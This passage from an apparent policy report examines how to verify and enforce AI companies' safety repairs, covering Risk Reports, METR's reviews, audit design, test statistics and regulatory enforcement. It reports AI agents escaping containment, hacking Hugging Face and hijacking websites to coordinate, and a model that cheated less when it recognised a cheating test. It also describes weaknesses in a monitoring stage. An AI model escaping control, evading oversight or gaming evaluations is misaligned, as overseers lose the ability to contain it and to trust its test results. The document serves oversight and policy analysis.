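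Their greatest remaining concern was that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The Roadmap cannot show whether they were right, because it tracks safety projects, while Anthropic discusses its decisions to release models in separate Risk Reports. They also complained that the company sets its own goals and judges its own progress. That remains true of the Roadmap, since Anthropic itself judged every outcome in the table.

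Another criticism was that Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation if it believes that no company can solve the problem alone. The company has since published one set of policy proposals and plans to publish another, on how governments can support independent evaluators, by 15 December 2026. This partly answers the criticism, although publishing a proposal is much easier than getting a government to adopt it.

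Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing or spending for its Roadmap goals, or required the board to approve the release of models above a certain capability. These seem like good candidates for firm commitments because a company can keep them even if its research fails despite everyone's best efforts. A developer could therefore keep flexible dates for uncertain research and make firm promises about money, staff and outside checks. This would avoid most of the problems Karnofsky describes, because no one would have to halt development over a safeguard that nobody yet knows how to build.

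### Dates for the White House Accord

The White House Accord began with firm language but no dates. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the signatories as saying they were "committed to doing this" whether or not the law required it. The closest the accord came to a deadline was saying that companies should identify and resolve problems "promptly".

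A government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, took up the Accord. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission head the task force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*), which adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December, members met the companies and set the first milestones. The terms, reported by CNA (2026), vary in strength. In the table, "committed" and "will aim" are the White House's words, while "agreed" is the news report's.

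| Date | Milestone | Wording | What would show that a company had met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | "agreed" | The name of its head and the date it started work |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | "agreed" | The auditor's name and the scope of the contract |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for introducing technical controls, including controls to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways | "agreed" | A published description of the process |
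| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | "committed" | The text of the standards |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance with the Accord | "will aim" | The date of the meeting and a summary of its findings |

Press coverage made these terms sound more uniform than they were. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report by the news site Semafor that the parties had set "official deadlines" for four central goals. But a company whose board committee had not met by 31 January would have missed only an aim. The weakest wording therefore applies to the committee that, under the Accord, must ensure that the company fixes any problems found. The companies promised in September to designate such a committee, so a company without one would be breaking the Accord.

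The milestone for technical controls is also weaker than it appears, because a company only has to announce by the end of December how it will introduce them. It could meet the milestone without having any new control in operation.

Another difficulty is that companies are to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor may have to start with the company's older rules or the auditor's own judgement. A board committee that meets in January may be reviewing standards that are only days old or still in draft. It could confirm that they exist but could hardly tell whether they work. The announcement, as CNA reports it, gives no date for an auditor's first assessment.

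The standards may also differ between companies. Under the Accord, signatories will meet regularly to set standards together, but Crowell & Moring warn that this could raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development. A cautious legal department might therefore prefer to keep its company's standards separate, which would make it harder to judge whether one company's minimum is lower than another's.

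The White House announced these dates four weeks before the earliest one, so the first results will come in January. The task force's report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due 120 days after the President announced the group on 4 October, which would be 1 February 2027, the day after the last milestones. The report could list which companies had met each milestone, along with the auditors' names and the standards, but the announced terms don't require this.

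## Progress reports and outside checks on them

Outsiders usually rely on a company's own progress reports to learn whether it has met its target dates, and the company has a strong incentive to present its work favorably. The reports' value therefore depends on what they must contain and who can check them.

### Status and activity

A useful progress report gives the current state of each open gap, measured the same way as last time, and the test result for each repair, including who ran the test. It also lists target dates that have slipped, with reasons and new dates, and any gaps found since the last report. The list of gaps has to carry over from one report to the next, because otherwise a company can drop a gap by no longer mentioning it.

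Many company reports list activities instead, such as training courses, new teams and revised procedures. These may be worthwhile, but a reader can't tell from the list whether a particular fault is still there. In the invented example, 140 staff accounts could copy the developer's model weights, though only 25 needed to. The table shows how that developer might describe the same three months in each style.

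| | Activity report | Status report |
|---|---|---|
| Open gap | "We strengthened access controls and trained 400 staff." | On 30 June, 41 accounts could copy the weights, down from 140. The target was 25. |
| Evidence of repair | "We carried out extensive testing." | A tester from another team tried to copy the weights from 20 unapproved accounts and succeeded from 3. |
| Slipped target | No mention | The repair missed its date of 30 June because an old backup system cannot restrict access by account. The new date is 15 September. |
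| New gap | No mention | Alerts do not reach security staff at weekends. The head of infrastructure security is responsible for the repair. |

The developer's security is the same in both columns but looks much worse in the second, so a company that can choose its own format will be tempted to use the first.

### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The G7 countries drew up the Hiroshima code of conduct, a voluntary code for organisations developing advanced AI. The OECD, an intergovernmental body, runs a reporting framework for the code, in which companies answer standard questions about how they manage risk. The OECD publishes the answers but does not audit them.

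Anthropic (2025) filed its answers in April 2025. When asked what practices it used to identify vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks and misuse, the company referred readers to sections of the Transparency Hub on its own website. The monitoring section describes practices such as regularly updating its usage policy and its methods of detecting misuse, but it identifies no weakness that a reader could ask about the following year.

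Referring to a live web page also makes it harder to compare filings from different years. Anthropic updated the summary of its hub in July 2026, so someone who follows the reference in the 2025 filing may read text written more than a year after it. A company could avoid this by putting its full answers in the filing, along with the status of anything it had described as unfinished.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

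Anthropic's Risk Reports come much closer to status reports. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company publishes one every three to six months. Each covers every model Anthropic has publicly released by a cutoff date no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers internal models that Anthropic decides pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than models in earlier reports. If the company releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks.

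A Risk Report sets out the threats Anthropic considered, its test results, the safeguards in place and how well they work. It then estimates the remaining risk from each threat and explains whether the benefits justify it. The most useful part for follow-up is the review of the previous report, in which Anthropic has to discuss noteworthy changes to the safeguards it described last time, including temporary lapses, and any Roadmap goals it failed to meet. Readers can therefore ask in August about a safeguard described in February.

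However, the policy doesn't require a running list of open gaps, and Anthropic decides which changes are noteworthy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve each report. Anthropic then publishes a redacted version, disclosing each redaction and usually giving a brief reason. At least 200 employees receive the full text and could object if the public version were misleading. Until July 2026, Anthropic promised the full text to all staff with regular clearance.

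The first report appeared in February 2026 and the second in mid-August. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary on the second, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that he had been sceptical of the exercise but changed his mind because Anthropic disclosed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it did not have to. He still disagreed with several of its arguments.

### From criticism to the next report

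In 2025, METR commented on Anthropic's pilot report about sabotage by AI models. Anthropic (2025) showed METR all the text withheld from the public, then edited the report in response to reviews. After Anthropic published its first full Risk Report, METR examined the section on automated research, which covered the danger that AI could take over scientific work and speed it up more than society could handle.

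Most of Anthropic's tests had become too easy to show whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The main question was whether the model could do so within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Five employees initially chose an answer above the lowest option, "Unlikely". Anthropic contacted them to clarify their answers and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

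METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several faults in this evidence. One of the five had never answered the question directly. "Unlikely" meant a probability below 50 per cent, so even with sixteen such answers the risk could be substantial. The survey's introduction described the survey to employees as a main input for "ruling out or in" a higher danger level, and a heading referred to abilities that "we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording might encourage low answers.

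METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It based this on its own tests of the model and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. But it did not consider Anthropic's own evidence enough to show that the risk was very low. The distinction matters for follow-up because a company could otherwise treat agreement with its conclusion as approval of its methods.

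METR began the review on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, and delivered two versions on 27 April. The original assessed the report as published, while the updated version assumed that Anthropic would make certain corrections. METR published both in May and recommended that readers use the original. This was sensible, because readers of the updated version alone would have missed the main text's criticism of errors that Anthropic was expected to correct.

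The table follows METR's criticisms into the August report, as Mowshowitz describes it.

| METR's criticism | What followed |
|---|---|
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a negative one. | METR expected a correction and dropped the point from its updated review. |
| Anthropic left out the word "modest" when describing the improvements to tools. | METR expected a correction and dropped the point from its updated review. |
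| The survey was small, and its wording and answer options were poor. | Engineers' opinions still featured in August. Mowshowitz mentions no change to the survey. |
| Anthropic had not shown that AI research would give early warning of automation in other fields. | Anthropic looked at several other fields, including robotics and biotechnology. |
| AI could speed up research dangerously without fully automating it. | Anthropic assessed the pace of AI progress and judged that AI had not yet doubled it. |
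| Anthropic should report other evidence, especially leading indicators. | Anthropic introduced a test called CoBench. |

CoBench measures how often a model can find the underlying cause of research problems that Anthropic has already solved. An unreleased model, Model 2, scored 62.8 per cent, against 54.8 per cent for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic thinks a score of 85 per cent would indicate a model capable of replacing its research staff. Readers can compare these scores with those in the next report, whereas the survey's answer of "Unlikely" gave them no number to compare.

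Anthropic studied other fields less thoroughly. For robotics, it relied on one interviewee, who estimated that AI had sped up research by 10 per cent. Anthropic was already monitoring the pace of AI progress before METR's review, so that row of the table is only partly a change.

It is hard to say how much METR influenced the rest, because Anthropic needed new measures anyway. Its old tests no longer registered improvements, and the company admitted in August that this made it less confident about Model 2 than in earlier assessments, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The clearest response to METR was the expected correction of two errors. The survey, the main target of METR's criticism, seems to have changed least.

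Even the overall rating is hard to track from one report to the next. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is, said that the rating for automated research stayed at "low". METR had summarised the February conclusion as "very low", although a passage it quoted from that report used "low". Without fixed definitions, a reader can't tell whether Anthropic thought the risk had changed.

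### The gap that the first report missed

One of the corrections in August concerned Anthropic's filters against dangerous biological content. Anthropic had discovered that they had been off for eleven months on platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the filters were still off when the February report came out. Anthropic had not considered these platforms as a source of risk.

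The company thought the gap was very unlikely to have increased the real-world danger, partly because most of the conversations were short. But it raised its assessment of the February risk from "very low" to "low" and admitted "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Progress reports should correct old claims in this way when a new gap undermines them. The company could do so because it had previously rated the risk instead of reporting only its activities.

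METR did not review the Risk Report's sections on chemical and biological weapons, and said so in a footnote. Its review therefore offered no assurance about the part of the report that turned out to be wrong. A headline saying that an outside organisation had reviewed the report would have hidden this, so companies should list the sections each reviewer covered.

A company can't report a gap it hasn't noticed. In a letter to Anthropic, Representative Greg Casar's office complained that the first of several security incidents involving Anthropic's models had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic began searching its evaluation records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Casar's office argued that nothing in Anthropic's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Having an outsider review the company's report won't solve this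 problem, because the reviewer starts with what the company already knows.

### When outside review is compulsory

METR's reviews were voluntary pilots. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only when a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge the conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. The company's leaders, its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in choosing directors, can decide that the omissions are significant.

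Anthropic narrowed the first condition in July 2026. Its threshold includes a doubling of the pace of AI progress that is probably due to AI's own contribution. The company clarified that a model would not meet this part if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic wanted the threshold to capture the start of runaway acceleration, but the change could delay when it owes the public an independent review.

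Since April the Trust has also been able to request a review of any Risk Report. According to Mowshowitz, it did not request one for the August report, and he thought it should at least do so next time. The August report would have been a good candidate because it corrected its predecessor and contained weaker evidence on automated research.

### Access, independence and the power to publish

When outside review is compulsory, the reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic can divide the sections among several reviewers, but at least one reviewer must see each section with only the omissions the law requires. The reviewers assess the evidence, the reasoning and Anthropic's decisions about what to withhold. They may publish their disagreements, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them, as long as they leave out confidential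 information.

Reviewers can see the company's argument in detail but have much less access to the company itself. Under the policy, Anthropic expects to spend some time answering their questions but doesn't promise them access to its systems or the records behind the report. A careful reader might notice that the analysis left out contractor platforms, but probably only someone who could inspect those platforms would discover that their filters were off.

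Under Anthropic's rules on independence, reviewing organisations may not have a financial interest in the company, and the people conducting the review may not have close personal relationships with its staff. Reviewers also should not depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue, reputation and success, so a reviewer could still earn most of its income from the industry. Anthropic chooses the reviewers after consulting the board, though the Trust must approve them. A reviewer that hopes for more work may soften its criticism without being asked to. One remedy would be for several companies to contribute to a fund, and for someone outside those companies to choose the reviewer and pay it from the fund.

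The publication terms for METR's actual review were weaker than those in the policy. Anthropic could remove sensitive information and, because the process was still a pilot, veto the whole review. It did neither, but METR wants future agreements to drop the general veto.

A company's veto over publishing a review matters even when unused, because the public normally sees only the reviews that the company allowed to appear. Anthropic reduced this problem by letting METR say publicly throughout the process that it was reviewing the report. If the review had never come out, people would have known to ask why. Any company that keeps a veto could easily offer the same protection.

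METR obtained better terms for a broader assessment of the risk that AI agents might act against the companies using them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and examine non-public evidence. The companies could approve which of that evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to METR's announcement, reposted as backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR also stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that it had left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. Readers cannot verify that statement, but it at least comes from the reviewer rather than the companies.

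### One-off reviews and annual audits

A one-off review goes out of date quickly. METR took about two months to examine the claims about Opus 4.6, and by the end it warned readers that its conclusions did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview. It also had no duty to check later whether Anthropic had acted on its recommendations.

An annual audit solves the second problem if auditors begin with the previous year's findings. Illinois's Senate Bill 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. But the gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms lasted eleven months, so it could have opened after one audit and closed before the next. To catch such temporary lapses, an auditor would need to examine the whole period since the last audit, not just what is in place on the day of the visit.

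The scope of an audit can also be too narrow. Anthropic's policy already provides for an outside review, about once a year, of whether the company followed its main procedures, but this review does not assess the substance of its decisions. Reviewers could confirm that Anthropic published a Risk Report on time and sent it to the right people without noticing that the report had overlooked a platform.

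Gallagher's more basic objection is that an audit is worth little if companies write weak standards for themselves. Anthropic, for example, has a separate framework for complying with California's safety law, and she considers that framework much thinner than the company's voluntary policy. She thinks an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed it, because it was easy to follow. She prefers the arrangement in American financial auditing, where an expert nonprofit overseen by a federal regulator writes the accounting standards, so companies can't pass an audit by writing themselves easier rules.

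Her objection is weaker for specific repairs. An auditor doesn't need a complete theory of AI safety to check whether 25 or 140 accounts can copy a model's weights. But someone still has to stop the developer from choosing an easy test.

### Evaluators inside the company

An outside evaluator embedded in a company could follow a repair as it happens. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having such evaluators. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to match the commitment. If these evaluators had a continuing presence and could choose what to examine, they would differ from the external auditors that companies agreed to hire under the White House Accord.

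Anthropic had already tried something similar on a small scale. According to rud.is, a METR staff member spent three weeks testing the systems that monitor AI agents inside the company, and Anthropic has since patched some of the weaknesses found. Anthropic said none was as severe as those it already knew about. Mowshowitz at first found this reassuring and then decided it wasn't, presumably because it meant Anthropic knew of worse weaknesses in its monitoring.

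With three weeks of direct access, evaluators found new faults that they could not have found by reading the company's report. A permanent evaluator could also retest the patches, attend the meetings where managers postpone a repair, and ask about systems left out of every report.

Evaluators embedded in a company may come to see problems as their colleagues do, and may hesitate to antagonise people whose cooperation they need every day. Confidentiality agreements could also stop them from telling anyone outside about a serious gap. An embedded evaluator therefore needs an employer other than the company, a fixed term that managers cannot cut short, and the right to publish at least the number and age of unresolved findings.

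The September pledges become easier to check once each company discloses who its evaluators are, when they start, which systems they can access and who pays them. Without those details, a company could count an occasional visitor with a staff pass as an embedded evaluator.

### Testing a repair

To decide whether a repair works, evaluators should begin by repeating the original test on both the old version and the repaired one. If the old version no longer fails, something about the test has changed, and a pass by the repaired version is weak evidence that the repair works.

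Outside checks also need enough attempts. An unrepaired model that gives a dangerous answer one time in five would still get through ten independent attempts without a failure about 11 per cent of the time. For 95 per cent confidence, ruling out a failure rate above roughly 10 per cent takes 30 attempts without a failure, and ruling out a rate above 1 per cent takes about 300.

Even 300 passes on the original prompt show only that the model now handles that prompt. Evaluators should also try unseen variants, with the request reworded, translated, spread over a long conversation or sent through a different product. They should also send harmless requests that resemble the dangerous one, since a model that refuses everything would otherwise pass.

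A model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek high scores by any means, including cheating. According to Mowshowitz, this model cheated significantly less when the researchers presented a coding task as a test for cheating, and it often reasoned that not cheating was the desired behaviour there. The version without the extra training showed no such change. An evaluator who used only the labelled test would have underestimated how much the trained model cheated. Some tests should therefore look like ordinary use, and evaluators should compare the results with records of what the model does in real use.

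The test must also cover the whole safeguard. Anthropic monitors its internal AI agents in two stages, and the second removes false alarms before staff review about 50 cases a week. That stage reduced false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of the test cases it also discarded most of the genuine problems. Someone who tested only the first stage would have greatly overestimated the monitoring. Similarly, Anthropic could have tested the biological filters on its main products every month and seen them pass while they remained off for its contractors. Verifying that repair means sending test requests through the contractor platforms and then through every other route to the models.

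Finally, evaluators should repeat the tests on the next model, and whenever the developer changes the filters or adds a new platform. They should keep some tests the same so that results are comparable, as Anthropic did when it tried the same eight questions on three generations of its biological filters. If a repair stops working, the developer should reopen the old entry rather than record a new gap, so that readers can see the fault has come back.

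## Escalating pressure when a gap stays open

A failed retest or missed target date may show that a gap is still open, but the company can leave it open unless someone imposes consequences for the delay.

### From a private question to a binding order

The least demanding form of pressure is a private question, which requires little more from the company than the time needed to answer. It lets the company clear up a misunderstanding or finish a repair without embarrassment. The Midas Project began this way when it asked Google about the updated Deep Think. But a company can easily ignore a question that nobody else knows about.

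Officials can put their questions to a developer on record with a formal letter. OpenAI faced several official demands for answers after July 2026, when AI agents it was testing escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that 15 states were jointly seeking an explanation. On 9 September Blumenthal (2026), a United States senator, wrote to Sam Altman about evidence that the agents had also hijacked public websites to coordinate. He was troubled by reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of these failures. A state attorney general can follow a letter with a subpoena, but a senator acting alone can't force a company to answer.

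Public criticism, whether in a news article or a safety ranking, can damage a company's reputation and alert officials to the gap. But once it is published, critics can no longer threaten to publicize the gap, and the company may feel less urgency to finish fixing it.

Losing customers or investors can cost a developer much more, but critics can rarely make that happen. A large business customer could refuse to renew its contract until a repair passes a test. But most individual users don't know which gaps are open, and investors may push the other way, as Hermle and Leicht predicted.

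A company under official inquiry has to pay lawyers and take up managers' time, even if investigators find nothing wrong. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an inquiry over sexualised images that people made with xAI's Grok. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September 2026. Around the end of that month, he served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026).

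The last step is a binding order, in which a court or regulator requires a particular change and can punish the company for disobeying. Later steps don't always hurt the company more than earlier ones. Losing a major customer can hurt more than an inquiry, and a week of bad press may hurt more than a small fine.

### Responsive regulation

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the lawyer and economist Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite, makes the classic argument for starting gently. It presents enforcement as a pyramid, with persuasion at the wide base, then warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of a licence and, at the tip, its permanent loss. A regulator starts at the base, moves up if the company resists, and comes back down once it cooperates.

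The reasoning for escalating pressure draws on game theory. A company and its regulator both do well if the company complies and the regulator is lenient. But the company may be tempted to exploit a lenient regulator, and the regulator may be tempted to punish a company that has been open about its faults. If they expect to deal with each other for years, the regulator can remove much of the temptation by being lenient when the company cooperates and penalizing it when it evades.

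Some companies want to obey the law or protect their reputation, and a regulator that punishes them immediately may turn them into opponents. Others obey only when it is profitable, and will take advantage of a regulator that never goes beyond persuasion. Since a regulator often can't tell which kind it is facing, Ayres and Braithwaite recommend starting with persuasion while making it clear that heavier penalties are available. They also recommend several steps in between, because if the only serious penalty would destroy the company, nobody expects the regulator to use it over a late fix.

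Robert Baldwin and Julia Black's *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008) questions whether regulators should always escalate one step at a time. Where a failure could be catastrophic, the harm may occur while the regulator is still sending warning letters. The paper also points out that regulators often lack the staff to keep returning to the same company, and that a company's response depends on its culture and circumstances as well as on the last penalty.

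In *The "Compliance" Trap* (2006), a study of Australia's competition regulator, Christine Parker found that tough enforcement can look unfair and provoke a backlash against the regulator when business leaders and politicians don't regard the offence as morally serious. A developer that misses its own target date could also complain that enforcement is unfair, especially if its competitors never set a date.

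In AI, different organizations also control different steps of the enforcement pyramid. The Midas Project can publish a criticism, but it can't issue a subpoena or promise that California won't act if a company cooperates. The company therefore gains less by responding early than it would if a single regulator controlled every step.

### When delay pays

A simple model helps to explain why companies put off repairs. Suppose a company decides each quarter whether to repair a gap now or wait. It will repair now if

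d × q × L > B

Here *d* is the chance that someone notices the missed repair, *q* is the chance that someone then acts, *L* is the loss that follows, and *B* is what the company gains by delaying another quarter. The gain might come from keeping engineers on a new product or avoiding a drop in sales.

In an illustrative case, the loss is $40 million, the chance of action is 0.2 and the gain from delay is $2 million. If the chance of notice is 0.5, the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.2 × $40 million, or $4 million, so the company fixes the gap. If the chance of notice falls to 0.2, the expected loss is $1.6 million, so the company waits. The expected loss equals the gain from delay when the chance of notice is 0.25.

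Better checking can therefore substitute for heavier penalties, which is a reason to fund verification even if lawmakers won't raise the fines. If the chance of notice were 0.2, the loss would have to rise from $40 million to $100 million to produce the same $4 million.

The model also suggests what goes wrong when pressure builds slowly and predictably. In the next example, everyone notices each missed repair, and the checker always escalates by one step each quarter. The losses are again invented.

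| Quarter | What follows if the gap stays open | Loss | Gain from delay | Company's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Private question | $0 | $2m | Delay |
| 2 | Formal letter | $0.1m | $2m | Delay |
| 3 | Public criticism | $0.5m | $2m | Delay |
| 4 | Some customers leave | $1.5m | $2m | Delay |
| 5 | Official inquiry | $8m | $2m | Repair |
| 6 | Binding order | $40m | $2m | Not reached |

The company waits a full year and repairs the gap just before the inquiry. It gains $8 million and loses $2.1 million, so it comes out $5.9 million ahead even though the checker caught every failure.

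If the checker moved faster, taking one step a month, the company would gain about $0.67 million from each month of delay. It would still accept the question, the letter and the criticism, but it would fix the gap before losing the customers, after three months instead of twelve.

A checker could also reserve the right to skip steps. If the company in the first example faces even a 20 per cent chance of going straight to the $40 million loss, and someone notices half of all missed repairs, it should make the repair in the first quarter. But companies may find such a checker arbitrary. As a compromise, the checker could announce in advance what will justify skipping steps, such as a gap that endangers lives, a misleading progress report or the return of a gap the company had declared closed.

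The model doesn't account for accidents caused by the gap, which may harm the company more than any regulator would. Most of the harm may fall on other people, so a delay that is profitable for the company can still be terrible for the public. The model also leaves out the company's ability to make gaps less likely to be noticed by recording fewer of them.

The formula also assumes that the company knows how to fix the gap. If it doesn't, as with OpenAI's safeguards for long conversations, a larger penalty can at most persuade it to restrict the product. People in companies also don't decide everything by expected cost. Engineers may fix a dangerous fault because they would be ashamed not to, and Ayres and Braithwaite's case for starting with persuasion relies partly on such motives.

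### The European Union

The EU has built a route from voluntary commitments to binding ones. Its AI Act imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models from 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for another year. In the meantime, developers could sign a Code of Practice that explained how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

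The Commission promised that, during the first year, it would assume good faith and help signatories comply if they had not carried out every commitment immediately. This gave companies time to build new procedures and a reason to discuss their shortcomings openly. But companies also knew when the leniency would end, so one that cared only about penalties could leave the most expensive work until the summer of 2026.

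From 2 August 2026 the Commission could send formal information requests under Article 91 of the Act. It must state the purpose of each request, the information required and the deadline for providing it. A company that gives no answer or a misleading one risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The deadline does not require the company to fix a gap, but the Commission can use the answer to establish whether a gap exists and what the company has done about it.

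If the answers are not enough, the Commission can test the model under Article 92. Under Article 93 it can ask the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict or withdraw the model. The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the model poses systemic risks and the developer offers commitments to reduce them during that dialogue, the Commission can make those commitments binding.

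For example, a developer might offer to extend its monitoring to every internal agent by 30 June. That date is a target until the Commission adopts a decision, which makes it an obligation. Because the developer designed the repair and chose a date it thought possible, this answers much of Karnofsky's objection to commitments that nobody knows how to meet.

When the Commission makes a commitment binding, it may also declare that there are no further grounds for action, so it could close the case before anyone has tested the repair. The decision therefore needs to specify a test, an independent tester and a date for repeating the test on the next model. A company might also contest a fine for breaking a binding commitment, because the Act's list of offences covers ignoring measures the Commission has requested but does not separately mention breaking such a commitment.

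Still, the possible fine is large enough to affect whether delay is worthwhile. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, a fine of 3 per cent would be $600 million. In the earlier example, where the chance of notice is 0.2, even a 2 per cent chance of such a fine after notice would outweigh a $2 million gain from delay.

### Japan

Japan's AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025, asks businesses to cooperate with government policy. The government can study cases in which AI has violated people's rights and then advise the companies involved, but the Act contains no penalties for ignoring that advice.

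Japan's guidance is close to the base of Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid without the upper levels, although the country's privacy, copyright and criminal laws still apply. Guidance may influence a company that has worked with the same ministry for years or wants government contracts. A foreign developer with little business in Japan has less to lose by ignoring it. If the government and companies keep their conversations private, outsiders can't tell whether the guidance led to fixes.

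### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53 makes a developer's own framework enforceable. Its main duties apply to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Their frameworks must cover catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model escapes human control. A developer that promises in its framework to run a particular test on every new model must run it, even if state law would not otherwise require it.

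Ayres and Braithwaite proposed a similar approach called enforced self-regulation, in which a regulator would approve each company's rules before enforcing them. SB 53 has no approval stage, so a developer can protect itself by writing "we aim to" instead of "we will". A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it can't weaken a promise quietly.

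The law also sets firm deadlines for reporting incidents. Developers generally have 15 days to tell the state about a loss of control that causes injury or damage, and 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, as Fortune (2026) reported in August. OpenAI called for rules that went beyond reporting.

Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. In the illustrative model, a company that gained $2 million from each quarter's delay would not be deterred by the maximum penalty of $1 million for one violation, even if it were certain to pay. The penalty may matter more because it comes with an official finding that customers, insurers and other states can use.

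New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California in requiring large developers to publish frameworks and keep to them, and requires them to report serious incidents within 72 hours. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, so repeat offences, such as letting the same gap return, could cost more. The Act also creates an AI office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which already oversees banks and insurers. If the state funds enough permanent staff, the office can ask the same company the same question every year.

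### The Midas Project's allegation

In September 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. The dispute concerned the framework that OpenAI had published in May to comply with the law. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, OpenAI committed in the framework to assess each new model for four kinds of risk and assign it a tier from one to three for each. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists the four risks as cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

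OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini reported that none of the documents accompanying these models gave a tier for any of the four risks. OpenAI had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework and placed Astra in the highest category for cyber risk. But the Midas Project pointed out that this framework has no assessment for loss of control, the danger that the Hugging Face attack had just brought to attention.

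OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as explaining how its practices met regulatory requirements, which suggests that it sees the two as one system. The reply is less convincing because the Preparedness Framework doesn't cover all four risks.

There is strong evidence that OpenAI did not publish the tiers, since anyone can read the documents. The evidence that it failed to assess the risks is weaker, because it could have assigned the tiers internally. The legal question may depend on whether the framework and SB 53 required publication as well as assessment. A regulator could quickly settle whether OpenAI assessed the risks by asking for the dated assessments of all three models.

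This was the Midas Project's second such accusation in 2026, after one over GPT-5.3-Codex in February. Fortune (2026) reported at the time that the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Confidentiality may protect an investigation and a company that turns out to be innocent, but it also leaves the accuser, the company's rivals and the public unsure whether anyone has acted on the accusation.

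### California's lawsuit

Official action came in November, but it was over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control while it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped, and that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

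A voluntary promise can thus carry legal weight even if SB 53 doesn't cover the promise or the company that made it. If a company tells customers that it monitors its agents constantly but doesn't, the state can call the statement misleading. However, this also gives a cautious legal department a reason to publish fewer details about safeguards.

Neither the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) nor the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) mentions the missing risk tiers in its account of the suit. A breach of SB 53 could in principle support the unfair competition claim, because unfair competition law covers unlawful business practices. But the lawsuit is not an official ruling on the Midas Project's allegation, and no court has yet ruled on the state's claims, according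 to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the state seemed to be singling out the company for a problem that every major developer had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general.

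The state describes that engagement differently, complaining that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI did tell the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but the state says the company refused to give details of all the incidents. If so, even an inquiry with subpoena power failed to produce a complete list of the failures that needed fixing.

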